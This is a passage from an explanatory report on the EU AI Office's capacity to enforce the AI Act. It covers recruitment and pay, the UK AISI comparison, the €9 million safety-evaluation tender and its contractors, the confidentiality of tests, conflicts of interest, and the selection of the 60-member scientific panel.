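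Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would count as good salaries in any member state and in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages in dollars, according to Transformer. A package of $1 million, or about €850,000 at the article's exchange rate, is roughly 12 times a grade 14 specialist's basic salary and expatriation allowance, which come to about €70,000 a year before deductions.

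No plausible pay rise would close that gap, but the Office doesn't have to win over everyone OpenAI or Google would hire. It also competes with universities, charities and other governments, and an extra few hundred euros a month or a longer contract could persuade someone to choose the Office over them.

### Why the UK hired faster

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most useful comparison because it also pays its staff from public funds. It started in 2023, a year before the AI Office, and studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models for the British government. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. A year later, the AI Office's safety unit had fewer than half as many technical staff.

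AISI can recruit much more widely than the AI Office. It tells applicants that it can work with "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles. It can also pay above normal civil service rates, according to Baneth, whereas the Commission has little room to depart from its pay scale. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government freed the institute from much of its usual bureaucracy so that it could operate like a start-up. AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's funding.

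Its senior hires probably helped as well, because researchers often choose a job for the people they would work with. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

AISI also has no law to enforce. Uuk suggested that this lets its staff concentrate on advanced models, while the AI Office has to run consultations, write guidance and handle cases. Headcounts are therefore a poor measure of how well each body recruits. A regulator needs lawyers and case handlers whom a research institute can do without, which partly explains the AI Office's smaller share of technical staff. But a specialist in Brussels can also help force a company to change a model, which was a selling point in the 2024 call on artificialintelligenceact.eu. AISI's lack of enforcement duties explains less of the gap than nationality, pay and hiring speed, all of which affect who can accept a job and when.

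### Staff who joined and left

The Office has attracted some strong people. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the first member of the AI Safety unit. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI. Simon Möller came from Google in Zurich and by early 2026 was a lead on AI safety at the Commission, according to tportal. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined in early 2025.

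Schellaert has since left. Transformer found from public LinkedIn profiles that at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI during 2025, and he may be one of them. Other departures may have gone unnoticed, because the Commission doesn't usually name junior officials. The known numbers are small, and Grosse-Holz moved in the opposite direction. But in a unit of about 40, losing one of the few people who know how a particular kind of test works can stop a project.

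The contract itself guarantees some turnover. If every member of a 38-person unit were a contract agent and stayed for the full six years, the unit would still lose about six people a year. Slow hiring makes each departure more expensive, as a simple formula shows:

share of posts empty = hiring time ÷ (hiring time + average stay)

If the Office starts looking for a replacement only when someone leaves, and takes nine months to find one, an average stay of six years would leave 11% of posts empty at any time, or about four out of 38. An average stay of three years would raise that to 20%, or about eight. Cutting hiring time to three months would leave about three posts empty with the same three-year stay, giving the Office almost five more people's work without new posts or higher pay.

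The July 2026 call could help with recruitment. The Commission will keep applicants' forms in a database and consult it whenever a post falls vacant, so managers won't have to advertise each post afresh. The benefit depends on testing candidates early and keeping in touch with them, because they may take other jobs before a post opens.

### The empty leadership posts

Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that when the Office opened, the Commission had filled every leading post except head of the AI Safety unit and Lead Scientific Adviser. These are the two posts most directly involved in model testing. The Commission expected to announce both appointments around that summer.

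The AI Safety unit had no permanent head for about 18 months, and Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran it in the meantime. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 19 December 2025) reported that the job had gone to an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. Delescluse took over in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and innovation funding, but had no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal. He knows how the Commission works, which is very useful to a unit that needs it to approve posts, contracts and legal decisions. But his lack of a background in AI safety made the empty scientific post a bigger problem.

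The post of lead scientific adviser took even longer to fill. The Commission first looked among its own staff, as MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that few officials would have the scientific standing for the job. They also argued that the adviser would influence hiring, and that without a respected scientist in the post the Office would struggle to attract others.

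The Commission then advertised the post of lead scientific adviser in November and December 2024. It received dozens of applications but had appointed nobody by May 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*), and the post was still empty that December. Verdict reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate on 3 August 2026, the day after enforcement began and about 20 months after applications closed. In the meantime, the Office had finished the code of practice for model providers and recruited much of its AI Safety unit without the scientist who was supposed to guide both.

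Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems (systems whose behaviour is partly random). Verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system will stay within set limits. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model as a whole, so evaluators test models by sampling their behaviour. His background should make him strict about what evaluators can conclude from such samples, but he will need colleagues with more hands-on experience of attacking language models.

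Abate also appears in the European Commission's list of experts on the scientific panel, which gives his nationality as Italian. The panel advises the Office and can send it formal warnings about models, so he could help write a warning and then help assess it. The simplest solution would be for him to step back from panel work while he is adviser.

### What the Commission could change

According to tportal, Jimmy Farrell of the AI policy think tank Pour Demain told Politico that the Office needs competitive pay, secure contracts and direct channels of communication. The Staff Regulations and the separate rules for contract and temporary staff allow some flexibility on pay and contracts.

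The Commission can hire temporary agents for highly specialised tasks and pay them on the better scale used for permanent officials. The European Commission (2025) set out the terms in an advertisement for a team leader in the Regulation and Compliance unit. It normally recruits at grade AD5, but may offer AD6 or AD7 where labour-market conditions justify it, and AD8 in very exceptional cases. An AD7 agent starts on a basic salary of €7,876 a month, 56% more than a contract agent in grade 14. The first contract can last three years instead of one.

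Hiring specialists as temporary agents has drawbacks. Existing officials and people who have passed an EU recruitment competition have priority, so the Commission can hire outsiders only if none of them is the best fit. The contract can be extended only once, for up to two years, which limits it to five years in total, compared with six for a contract agent. Cost is the bigger obstacle. If a temporary agent costs about as much as an official, at €188,000 a year, the money set aside for 48 external staff in 2027 would pay for about 26. The Office would do better to use these contracts for five or six senior evaluators who can train and check the others than to convert every post. The 2025 vacancy shows that the Office can hire this way, although that post was for an experienced lawyer.

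Contract agents receive a basic salary and a fixed set of allowances, which includes payments for shift work, children and travel but nothing for scarce skills. Adding an AI supplement like the extra pay available at AISI would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Staff Regulations. That could take years, and translators, nuclear inspectors and cybersecurity staff would all have a case for the same treatment. A supplement is therefore unlikely to be available in time for the 2027 recruits.

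Under a secondment, a national authority or another public employer can lend the Commission an expert and keep paying the salary. The Office already uses secondments. The European Commission (2025) advertised one in its AI innovation unit with a deadline in November 2025, though the work was policy coordination. For model testing, the natural lenders are national AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies, which already employ suitable people and may be able to spare one for a year or two. However, they may want that person back at short notice, especially during an incident that affects several countries at once. Borrowing experts from AI companies would create a conflict of interest.

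**Nationality waivers.** The Commission told Kroet that EU rules allow the institutions to employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, based on the needs of the service. Such appointments can provoke strong political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after criticism from Emmanuel Macron and others. The Commission said it would prefer a European as Lead Scientific Adviser too. The objection is strongest for senior people who influence decisions against American companies, and much weaker for an engineer who maintains the test environment. The scientific panel already includes experts from outside the EU. Waivers for a few such technical posts would give the Office access to British researchers, many of whom live two hours from Brussels by train.

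The Commission can offer some contract agents indefinite contracts, but only in certain offices, agencies, delegations and representations. The AI Office is not one of these offices, because it is a directorate within a Commission department. Turning it into an agency would require new legislation. In the meantime, the Commission can decide on renewals early and make them long. A specialist who learns in the ninth month that the contract will run for another three years has much less reason to consider other jobs.

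## Buying and borrowing expertise from outside the AI Office

Contractors hired through a tender worth about €9 million have been building safety tests for the AI Office since early 2026, whereas the contract agents in the latest recruitment call won't arrive before 2027. The Office can also ask two EU bodies for help without a tender: the Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

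### The 2025 tender

In its procurement notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission asks for contractors to help the Office monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. The notice cites Articles 92 and 93, along with Article 89, which lets the Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act. Organisations could bid separately for any of the six lots.

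| Lot | Subject | Value announced in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software and methods for evaluating AI agents | €1.08 million |

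These values add up to €9.08 million, the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. When the call opened in July, the estimate was €9.33 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing in the Romanian tender database licitatia.ro, so at least one lot had probably grown. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe programme. The Commission plans to pay its 2027 recruits from the same programme.

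The first five lots share a set of tasks, though their scope varies:

- workshops with the Office to work out how a harm could come about, in which scenarios, and at what threshold it becomes serious
- new tests that only the Commission holds
- fitting existing public tests into the same risk framework
- a standard procedure and report template for risk assessments
- complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it
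- regular briefings on new models, incidents, mitigations and elicitation techniques (ways of getting the best performance out of a model)

Lot 6 pays for an interface for testing agents (models that carry out long tasks by using other software), cloud support, and a method for running difficult agent benchmarks. The Office still has to decide what to test with these tools. In its online FAQ, the European Commission cites the lot as an example of its response to agents, and calls its regulatory thinking about them "only preliminary".

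FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does safety research and red-teaming, leads the CBRN lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling. The three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN expertise and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. FAR.AI also does the red-teaming for the manipulation lot, as a subcontractor.

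SecureBio (2026) says that, for its share of the work, it will adapt existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threats that no test yet covers, and build the software to run them. It will also measure how well human experts do on the same tasks, to help judge whether a model's score of, say, 40% is alarming or trivial.

The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot. Its collaborators are TNO (a Dutch applied research institute), Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. They will design risk models, evaluations, and a "technical compliance toolkit". The project started with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. FAR.AI also gives a three-year term, although its earlier newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*, mentioned only the next year. EU rules require the Commission to publish an award notice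 for contracts of this size, where readers can look up the leads of the other four lots.

Before the tender, Technopolis helped the Office prepare the code of practice for model providers under another contract connected with the AI Act. In the European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, the same department sought multilingual chatbots to explain the AI Act and the Digital Services Act to the public. That contract adds nothing to the Office's ability to test models, so any assessment of technical capacity should consider what each purchase is for.

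### Buying an evaluation, step by step

The Office has to write the specification before it knows who will do the work. If it asks only for "a benchmark of biological risk", a contractor could meet the terms with 500 textbook questions, although a model that answers them correctly may be little help in a laboratory. Staff need to know which tests exist, what they miss and what result would change the Office's assessment of a model.

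They also need to know some statistics. Suppose 30% of people complete a task unaided and the Office wants to detect a rise to 50% among people using the model. An uplift study would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At two days per person and €300 a day, the participants alone would cost €108,000, or 6% of the CBRN lot. A study with 20 people per group would be much cheaper but probably miss the effect.

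MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender on 2 May, but the spring publication was apparently only an advance notice, since the Future of Life Institute wrote that the Office would "soon" be looking for contractors. The call itself was open for 46 days, from 10 July to 25 August, mostly in the European holiday season. A consortium of six organisations would have struggled to form in that time without the advance notice.

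"OP" in the reference number stands for open procedure, in which any eligible organisation can bid in a single round. Staff need to know the market at this stage, because requiring high turnover or long experience of EU projects can exclude the small laboratories that do the best testing and leave only general consultancies. The UK's AISI received 18 bids for a contract on cyber and autonomous capabilities, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. It chose Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025. The contract was worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate and more than the EU's cyber and loss-of-control lots combined.

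EU financial rules let the Commission choose a bid on price, on cost or on the best ratio of price to quality. If it uses the ratio, the weights given to price and quality can decide the winner. Suppose bidder A scores 85 out of 100 for quality and asks €1.8 million, while bidder B scores 70 and asks €1.2 million. If quality counts for 70% and the cheapest bid gets full marks for price, A wins by 79.5 points to 79. If quality counts for 60%, B wins by 82 to about 78. The quality marks therefore have to be accurate, but evaluators who have never run a safety test will tend to score how well a bid is written. A short sample test in each bid would give them something better to judge.

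Once the contract is running, the Office orders the on-demand evaluations through separate work orders. A good order fixes at least these points:

- the question, and the result that would answer it
- the exact version of the model, with or without its safeguards
- the number of attempts per task and the tools the model may use
- the days the contractor must spend trying to elicit dangerous behaviour
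- the logs it must hand over

The fourth point matters because a team that finds nothing in 30 days gives the Office much stronger evidence than a team that finds nothing in three. Access also needs planning, because only the Commission can demand it under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. If the Office signs the order before access is secured, it may have to pay specialists while they wait.

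Contractors should deliver the code, raw transcripts, grading instructions and failed runs with the report. The Office can't reconstruct these from a summary, and it would need them if a provider challenged the findings in court.

Staff then must decide whether to accept the work. EU rules normally allow 60 days to approve a report and pay for it, or 90 days for technical services that are particularly complex to evaluate. That is enough time to rerun part of the test, try it on an old, weak model and regrade a sample of answers by hand. Regrading matters because many tests use another model as the grader. If the grader wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts, a model that never succeeds will score 10%, and a report might present that as an early sign of danger.

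If all this takes a third of one specialist's time for each lot, the six lots need two people, or a tenth of the documented minimum of 20 technical staff in the AI Safety unit. Extra evaluations would take more staff time.

### What €1.8 million buys

The CBRN lot's €1.8 million budget would buy 2,000 days of work if all of it paid for specialists at €900 a day. That equals about 9.5 specialist-years, assuming each specialist works 210 days a year. The table shows the effect of other daily rates.

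| Daily rate | Days | Specialist-years | Full-time people over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 | 3,000 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| €900 | 2,000 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| €1,200 | 1,500 | 7.1 | 2.4 |

At the middle rate, the budget pays for the equivalent of about three full-time people across the six organisations in FAR.AI's consortium, or 2.6 if €300,000 goes on computing, travel and study participants. The number of partners is therefore a poor guide to capacity. Having many partners does widen the range of expertise, since a virologist can work on the project for 20 days a year and spend the rest elsewhere.

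The budget can support regular testing but leaves little money for uplift studies in real laboratories, which cost far more than questionnaires. The earlier workload estimate assumed six evaluations a year, each taking 40 person-weeks across four risk areas. If a quarter of that effort concerns CBRN risks, each evaluation needs 50 contractor days, or €45,000. Eighteen evaluations over three years would cost €810,000, with just under €1 million left for risk models, new tests and briefings.

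At the same rate, the whole tender would pay for about 16 full-time specialists for three years. That would be a large addition to the Office's own 20 to 38, though some of the money will go on software and computing.

A contract agent costs the Commission about €101,000 a year, or roughly €480 per working day, so a contractor at €900 a day costs nearly twice as much per day. But the Office pays a contractor only for the days it orders. Under these assumptions, an employee is cheaper once there are more than about 112 days of work a year. Someone who maintains the test environment or reads providers' safety reports will easily work more days than that and should be on the staff, but the Office probably won't need a radiological weapons expert for that many days.

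### The Joint Research Centre and ENISA

The Joint Research Centre is part of the Commission, so the Office can give it work without a call for tenders and share case material with it more easily than with a private firm. The Centre's research on what counts as a general-purpose model helps the Office classify models, for example when a provider argues that a modified model isn't a new one.

Since 2023 the Centre has also hosted the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose researchers help the Commission examine online platforms' algorithms under the Digital Services Act. This experience has become more relevant to the AI Office since the Omnibus extended the Office's remit to those platforms. However, the Centre serves many other Commission departments and has to recruit under similar pay and nationality rules. It is better suited to questions that take months, such as how to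 set a threshold, than to an urgent test of a new model.

ENISA supports DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to the Mythos model, according to Agence Europe. ENISA's main job is to help EU countries and institutions protect their networks, so its staff would use Mythos to look for weaknesses in European software and try to get them fixed. The AI Office has to establish whether Anthropic properly assessed and reduced the model's risks. Both might run the same hacking test, but the Office would also want Anthropic's internal records.

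The offer also predates the Office's enforcement powers. A company that volunteers access can choose the version, the conditions and the end date, and it may limit what ENISA shares with the regulator. The Office can use what ENISA learns to decide what to request, but it should obtain evidence for a case through its own binding request under Article 91 or 92. ENISA could still lend the Office staff who can interpret cyber evaluation results, which would save a contractor's fee.

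### Speed, rare skills and passports

Buying expertise was faster than hiring, but by less than one might expect. About eight months passed between the advance notice and the start of Technopolis's project, including four to five months after bids closed. The 2024 hiring round was still unfinished more than eight months after its deadline. The larger gain comes once a contract is in place, because the Office can then order an evaluation in weeks. This applies only to the kinds of risk covered by the six lots, and an unforeseen kind might need a new tender.

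The need for rare skills is a stronger reason to hire contractors. SecureBio brought a finished virology test and experience from an earlier contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A newly hired biologist in Brussels would need a year or more to build a similar test and would have few colleagues who could check it.

Contractors' employees also don't need to be EU citizens. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American and GovAI is British, so the Commission can now draw on people its citizenship rule would normally bar it from hiring. The political objection to foreign officials is weaker for contractors because they don't make the decisions. EU financial rules let the Commission contract out technical and preparatory tasks but not the exercise of public authority or discretionary judgement, so an official must still decide whether a risk is acceptable or a fine is justified.

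### Dependence, and what happens after 2028

Critics of outsourcing worry that the Office will become dependent on its suppliers, and for some tasks there may be very few to choose from. In October 2025, AISI hired SaferAI, without a competition, to review its risk assessment methods for about £63,500. AISI cited "technical reasons" for not holding a competition, according to the notice on Find a Tender, the UK's procurement service. AISI's larger contract attracted 18 bids, which shows that competition exists for broader work, although nobody outside AISI knows how many of the bids were good.

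The Commission's standard service contract offers some protection by giving the EU ownership of new material that a contractor produces for it, and a licence to use older material built into the result. The special conditions of each contract can change this, so the Office's staff should check them. On the standard terms, the Commission would own SecureBio's custom tests but only hold a licence for the Virology Capabilities Test.

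Even if the Office owns a test, it needs staff with the skill to maintain it. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, and once every model scores 95%, someone has to write harder questions. The Commission's recruitment call describes the Office as the EU's "central point of expertise" on AI, which would be hard to defend if only its suppliers could update its tests. A simple safeguard is to accept a test only after two of the Office's own staff have run it from start to finish without the contractor's help, because if they can't, the software or instructions are unfinished.

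The Office could also lose much of its outside expertise within a few weeks, because Technopolis's project finishes at the end of 2028 and FAR.AI's three years end at about the same time. Employees leave too, but usually not all at once. On the 2025 timetable, the Office would have to publish an advance notice by May 2028 and a call by July to have replacement contracts in place for January 2029. It would have to write the specifications just before the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products take effect in August. Digital Europe will have ended by then, so the money would have to come from the next financial framework. Staggering the next contracts would help, as would pairing each contractor with a named member of staff from the first workshop onwards.

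### Keeping tests and model data confidential

Outside evaluators may see a provider's secrets, such as source code, unreleased results or a way around its safeguards, as well as the Commission's confidential test questions. The tender calls for tests that are private to the Commission because a test loses much of its value if its questions leak and a developer trains a model on them. Questions about CBRN risks may themselves be dangerous to publish.

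Article 78 of the AI Act requires any person or organisation involved in applying the Act to keep information confidential, including source code. The Commission's standard contract adds a separate duty that lasts as long as the information remains confidential, and requires the Commission's written approval for subcontractors who weren't in the bid. The Commission can act on these terms after a leak, but they can't restore the secrecy of a leaked test.

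The better protection is to give fewer people access. A contractor can build a test for the Office's staff to run on the Commission's own computers, so the contractor never sees the provider's data or the result. Lot 6 could make this practical by giving the Office its own place to run agent tests. Red-teaming is harder to separate this way because a skilled attacker has to see how the model responds before choosing the next attack. For that work, the Office could bring a few named people into a secure room instead of giving six organisations access.

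### Evaluators who also work for AI companies

AI companies are among the main customers for safety evaluations, so many of the people who can test a model for the Commission have tested one for its developer. Wout Schellaert did so before he joined the AI Office. A contractor that hopes for more work from a company may hesitate to write a damning report about it. But if the Office excluded everyone with such experience, it would lose much of the market, including people who know where to look for gaps because they have worked inside a company's testing process.

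Under Article 92 of the AI Act, experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, including independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A contractor that builds tests or gives briefings isn't necessarily acting under that article, so a firm might be eligible to write a test but not to carry out an Article 92 evaluation. The Office should settle the firm's role before signing the work order.

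The Commission's standard contract covers the rest. Contractors must avoid conflicts of interest and professional conflicting interests (other commitments that could affect how well they do the job), and must report any that arise. That duty works better if the Office asks specific questions before each order:

- Which model providers have paid the organisation in the past two years, and what share of its income came from them?
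- Is it negotiating with any of them now?
- Have the people on this project worked on the model in question?
- Does anyone on the team hold shares in the company or its competitors?

If the answer is yes, the Office could still give the task to another member of the consortium or have its own staff repeat the decisive part. The lots also overlap enough that a red team from one could sometimes check work done under another, but FAR.AI is in two of them, so the second opinion might come from the same people.

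Contractors could be biased for reasons other than payment by companies. SaferAI helps the Office assess CBRN risks and has campaigned for the Office to use its enforcement powers early. A provider facing a fine could say that SaferAI had made up its mind beforehand. Technopolis helped prepare the code of practice, which might make it slower to notice risks that the code misses. Oxford academics work on Technopolis's lot, so someone other than their colleague Alessandro Abate, the Lead Scientific Adviser, should approve their reports. The on-demand evaluations create a smaller incentive for bias, since a contractor earns more if it finds a reason for another test.

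None of these connections proves that anyone's work is biased, and a field this small will always have some. They become a bigger problem if the Office discovers them late. If a provider's lawyers reveal an undisclosed client after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the Office may have to repeat the evaluation.

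## Selecting the 60 members of the scientific panel

The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, for a renewable term of two years. They keep their own jobs, mostly at universities, and the AI Office can ask them for advice without a tender or an employment contract. Unlike contractors, they can also send the Office a formal warning about a model on their own initiative. A company fined after such a warning will look closely at the experts who sent it, so their independence matters as much as their knowledge.

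### From the AI Act to the appointments

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up the panel but leaves the details to an implementing act, a type of secondary law that the Commission adopts after consulting a committee of member states. The Commission set out those details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Three months later, it announced the call for applicants in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It announced the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

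| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts the regulation on the panel |
| 16 June 2025 | The call for experts opens |
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties begin |
| 14 September 2025 | The call closes |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints 60 experts |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |

The Commission chose the panel ten months after providers' duties began and 62 days before it could enforce them. The call for applications was open for 90 days, and the Commission then took 260 days to choose the members. If choosing had also taken 90 days, the panel would have been in place by mid-December 2025.

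The gap mattered little for warnings, because the Office had no powers to act on them before August 2026. It mattered more for preparatory work such as developing tests and advising on which models pose systemic risk. For example, the Office had to specify its €9 million safety tender before it had a panel to consult. The members first met in person on 23 November, nearly six months after their appointment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

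If the next selection takes as long as this one, the Commission will have to open a call around mid-June 2027 to have new members in place when the current term ends. It can renew existing members instead, and the regulation sets no limit on how many times.

### What candidates had to show

Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a professional record and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects, according to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). They also had to demonstrate expertise in at least one of eight areas:

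- evaluating models' capabilities, tendencies and effects
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks
- misuse and deployment risks, including weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and discrimination
- cyber offence
- providers' own cybersecurity, including the theft of model weights
- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour or self-replication
- measuring training compute

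Applicants needed expertise in only one area, so a virologist with no background in machine learning could qualify. The Commission had to get the right mix of expertise from the selection as a whole.

All eight areas concern general-purpose AI. The Commission chose this focus because the rules on those models were the first that the panel would help to enforce. But national authorities can also ask the panel for help with ordinary AI systems, and the regulation would have allowed the Commission to seek experts in particular sectors. An authority investigating recruitment software, for example, may find that nobody on the panel knows the field well.

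Applicants sent a letter of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests. They could add a statement from a national public authority vouching for their expertise, which gave governments a way to support the candidates they preferred. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) urged the Commission not to trust such recommendations blindly. Kai Zenner is the digital policy adviser of Axel Voss, the MEP who wanted 200 enforcement staff.

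Zenner put the number of applicants in the hundreds. A spokesman for a Czech university with two successful candidates put it at more than 1,000, according to Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. With 1,000 applicants, about one in 17 would have got a place. Suitable candidates who missed out go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members during the two-year term.

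Panel members, unlike the AI Office's own staff, don't have to be EU citizens. They include the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, an American who worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024.

### The quotas and the published list

The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. It may leave a country out if no suitable national applies, or if including that country would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. EU and EEA nationals must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, and the regulation allows no exception to this minimum.

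The European Commission publishes the members' names and nationalities. A count of that list gives these results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| No more than 60 members | 60 |
| At least one national of each EU country | All 27 countries present, with 47 members in total |
| At least one national of each other EEA country | Iceland and Norway have one each, Liechtenstein none |
| No more than three per EU or EEA country | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each |
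| At least 48 EU and EEA nationals | 49, or 82% |

The other 11 members are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians, and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Switzerland doesn't count towards the four-fifths because the regulation includes only those members of the European Free Trade Association that are also in the EEA. Zenner counted it, and the European Commission made the same mistake in its announcement of the call, which referred to all members of the association.

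The panel meets the four-fifths rule with one seat to spare, so it would break the rule if the Commission replaced two departing EU nationals with Americans. Sixteen countries have only one member each, and if any of those members left, the Commission would have to try to find a replacement from the same country.

Gender balance is a goal, but there is no quota. Under the regulation, the Commission prefers a candidate of the underrepresented gender only when two candidates are equally qualified. The published list doesn't record gender, but first names suggest that about 25 of the 60 members are women.

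### What the quotas cost and what they add

Member states had to approve the regulation, and Zenner says they used this power to press the Commission for national quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have someone ready to deal with the most advanced models, and he wanted the Commission to make full use of the exceptions. It apparently used them only for Liechtenstein, if at all, which has about 40,000 inhabitants.

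The list gives a rough upper limit on the effect of the one-per-country minimum. The rule can have changed the outcome only for the 16 members (27% of the panel) who are their country's sole national. The actual number must be lower, because some of them would have earned a place anyway. One is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the only Irish member, whom the other experts then nominated as chair. The ceiling of three may have excluded strong candidates from the seven countries that reached it, but this effect is harder to estimate without the reserve list. The limit on outsiders probably excluded few people, since the Commission filled only 11 of the 12 seats available to them.

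The quotas also restricted the Commission less than they might appear to, because they are based on nationality and not on where people work. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. The other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced the appointment of its research scientist Mantas Mazeika, one of two Lithuanians (CAIS, 2026). Conversely, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of three researchers, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who count as third-country nationals because they are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese.

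The quotas are useful because a panel with nationals of every member state can judge a model's answers in most EU languages, for example to check whether a chatbot manipulates people as readily in Estonian as in English. Members who still work in their own country may also know the national authority that asks for help. Those who left years ago can still judge answers in its language but are less likely to know the authority.

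No rule limits how many members can come from one institution. The panel includes three current and two former members of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Both Czech members work in the same faculty in Ostrava, and ten of the 60 panel members are from ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. Colleagues tend to share methods, so they may overlook the same problems. The Commission can reduce that risk by mixing institutions when it forms small teams.

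### The chair and vice-chair

The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Cambridge centre, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Moës, one of the three Belgians, is chief executive of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance.

Under the regulation, the members recommend two of their number by simple majority (at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled), and the Commission then appoints them. The Commission's page on the panel mentions only the nominations. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission was calling Ó hÉigeartaigh the panel's Chair in *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), so it has presumably confirmed him. Both terms last as long as the panel's and can be renewed once, which limits each appointee to four years in the post.

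The chair has some say over members' tasks because the Commission must consult him before assigning them. Two of Ó hÉigeartaigh's current colleagues and two former members of his centre are on the panel, so he could leave their assignments to Moës.

### What the independence rule forbids

Under Article 10(2) of the implementing regulation, independence from AI providers means that a member may not be an employee of a provider or have a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

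The call left out that last condition and required candidates to have no contract with a provider, either when they applied or during their term. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT. It might also exclude the staff of any university that has built an AI tool and put it into service under its own name, since the Act can treat such a university as a provider. The regulation's wording is more practical, but it leaves the Commission to decide which contracts are harmless. Because the regulation is the binding text, a member who signed a small contract during the term could argue that its milder rule applies.

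In their declaration of interests, applicants must list relevant jobs, consultancy, advisory posts, research funding, testimony and lobbying from the past five years. They must also declare relevant patents and investments, and any interests of their spouse, children or parents that could seem to compromise the applicant. A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the candidate, or appoint the person but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

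The table applies these rules to some common situations.

| Situation during the term | Must the member declare it? | Can the person serve? |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a model provider | Yes | No |
| Advises a provider for a fee | Yes | Not under the call; under the regulation, only if the work couldn't affect independence |
| Left a provider two years ago | Yes | Yes, unless the Commission finds a conflict |
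| Belongs to a laboratory with a grant from a provider | Yes | Yes, unless the Commission finds a conflict |
| Works for an organisation that tests a provider's models | Yes | Probably, perhaps with restrictions |
| Owns €50,000 of shares in one provider | Yes | Yes, unless the Commission finds a conflict |
| Owns €9,000 of shares in each of five providers | Not under the question on investments | Probably |
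| Has a sister who works for a provider | Not under the question on family | Probably |

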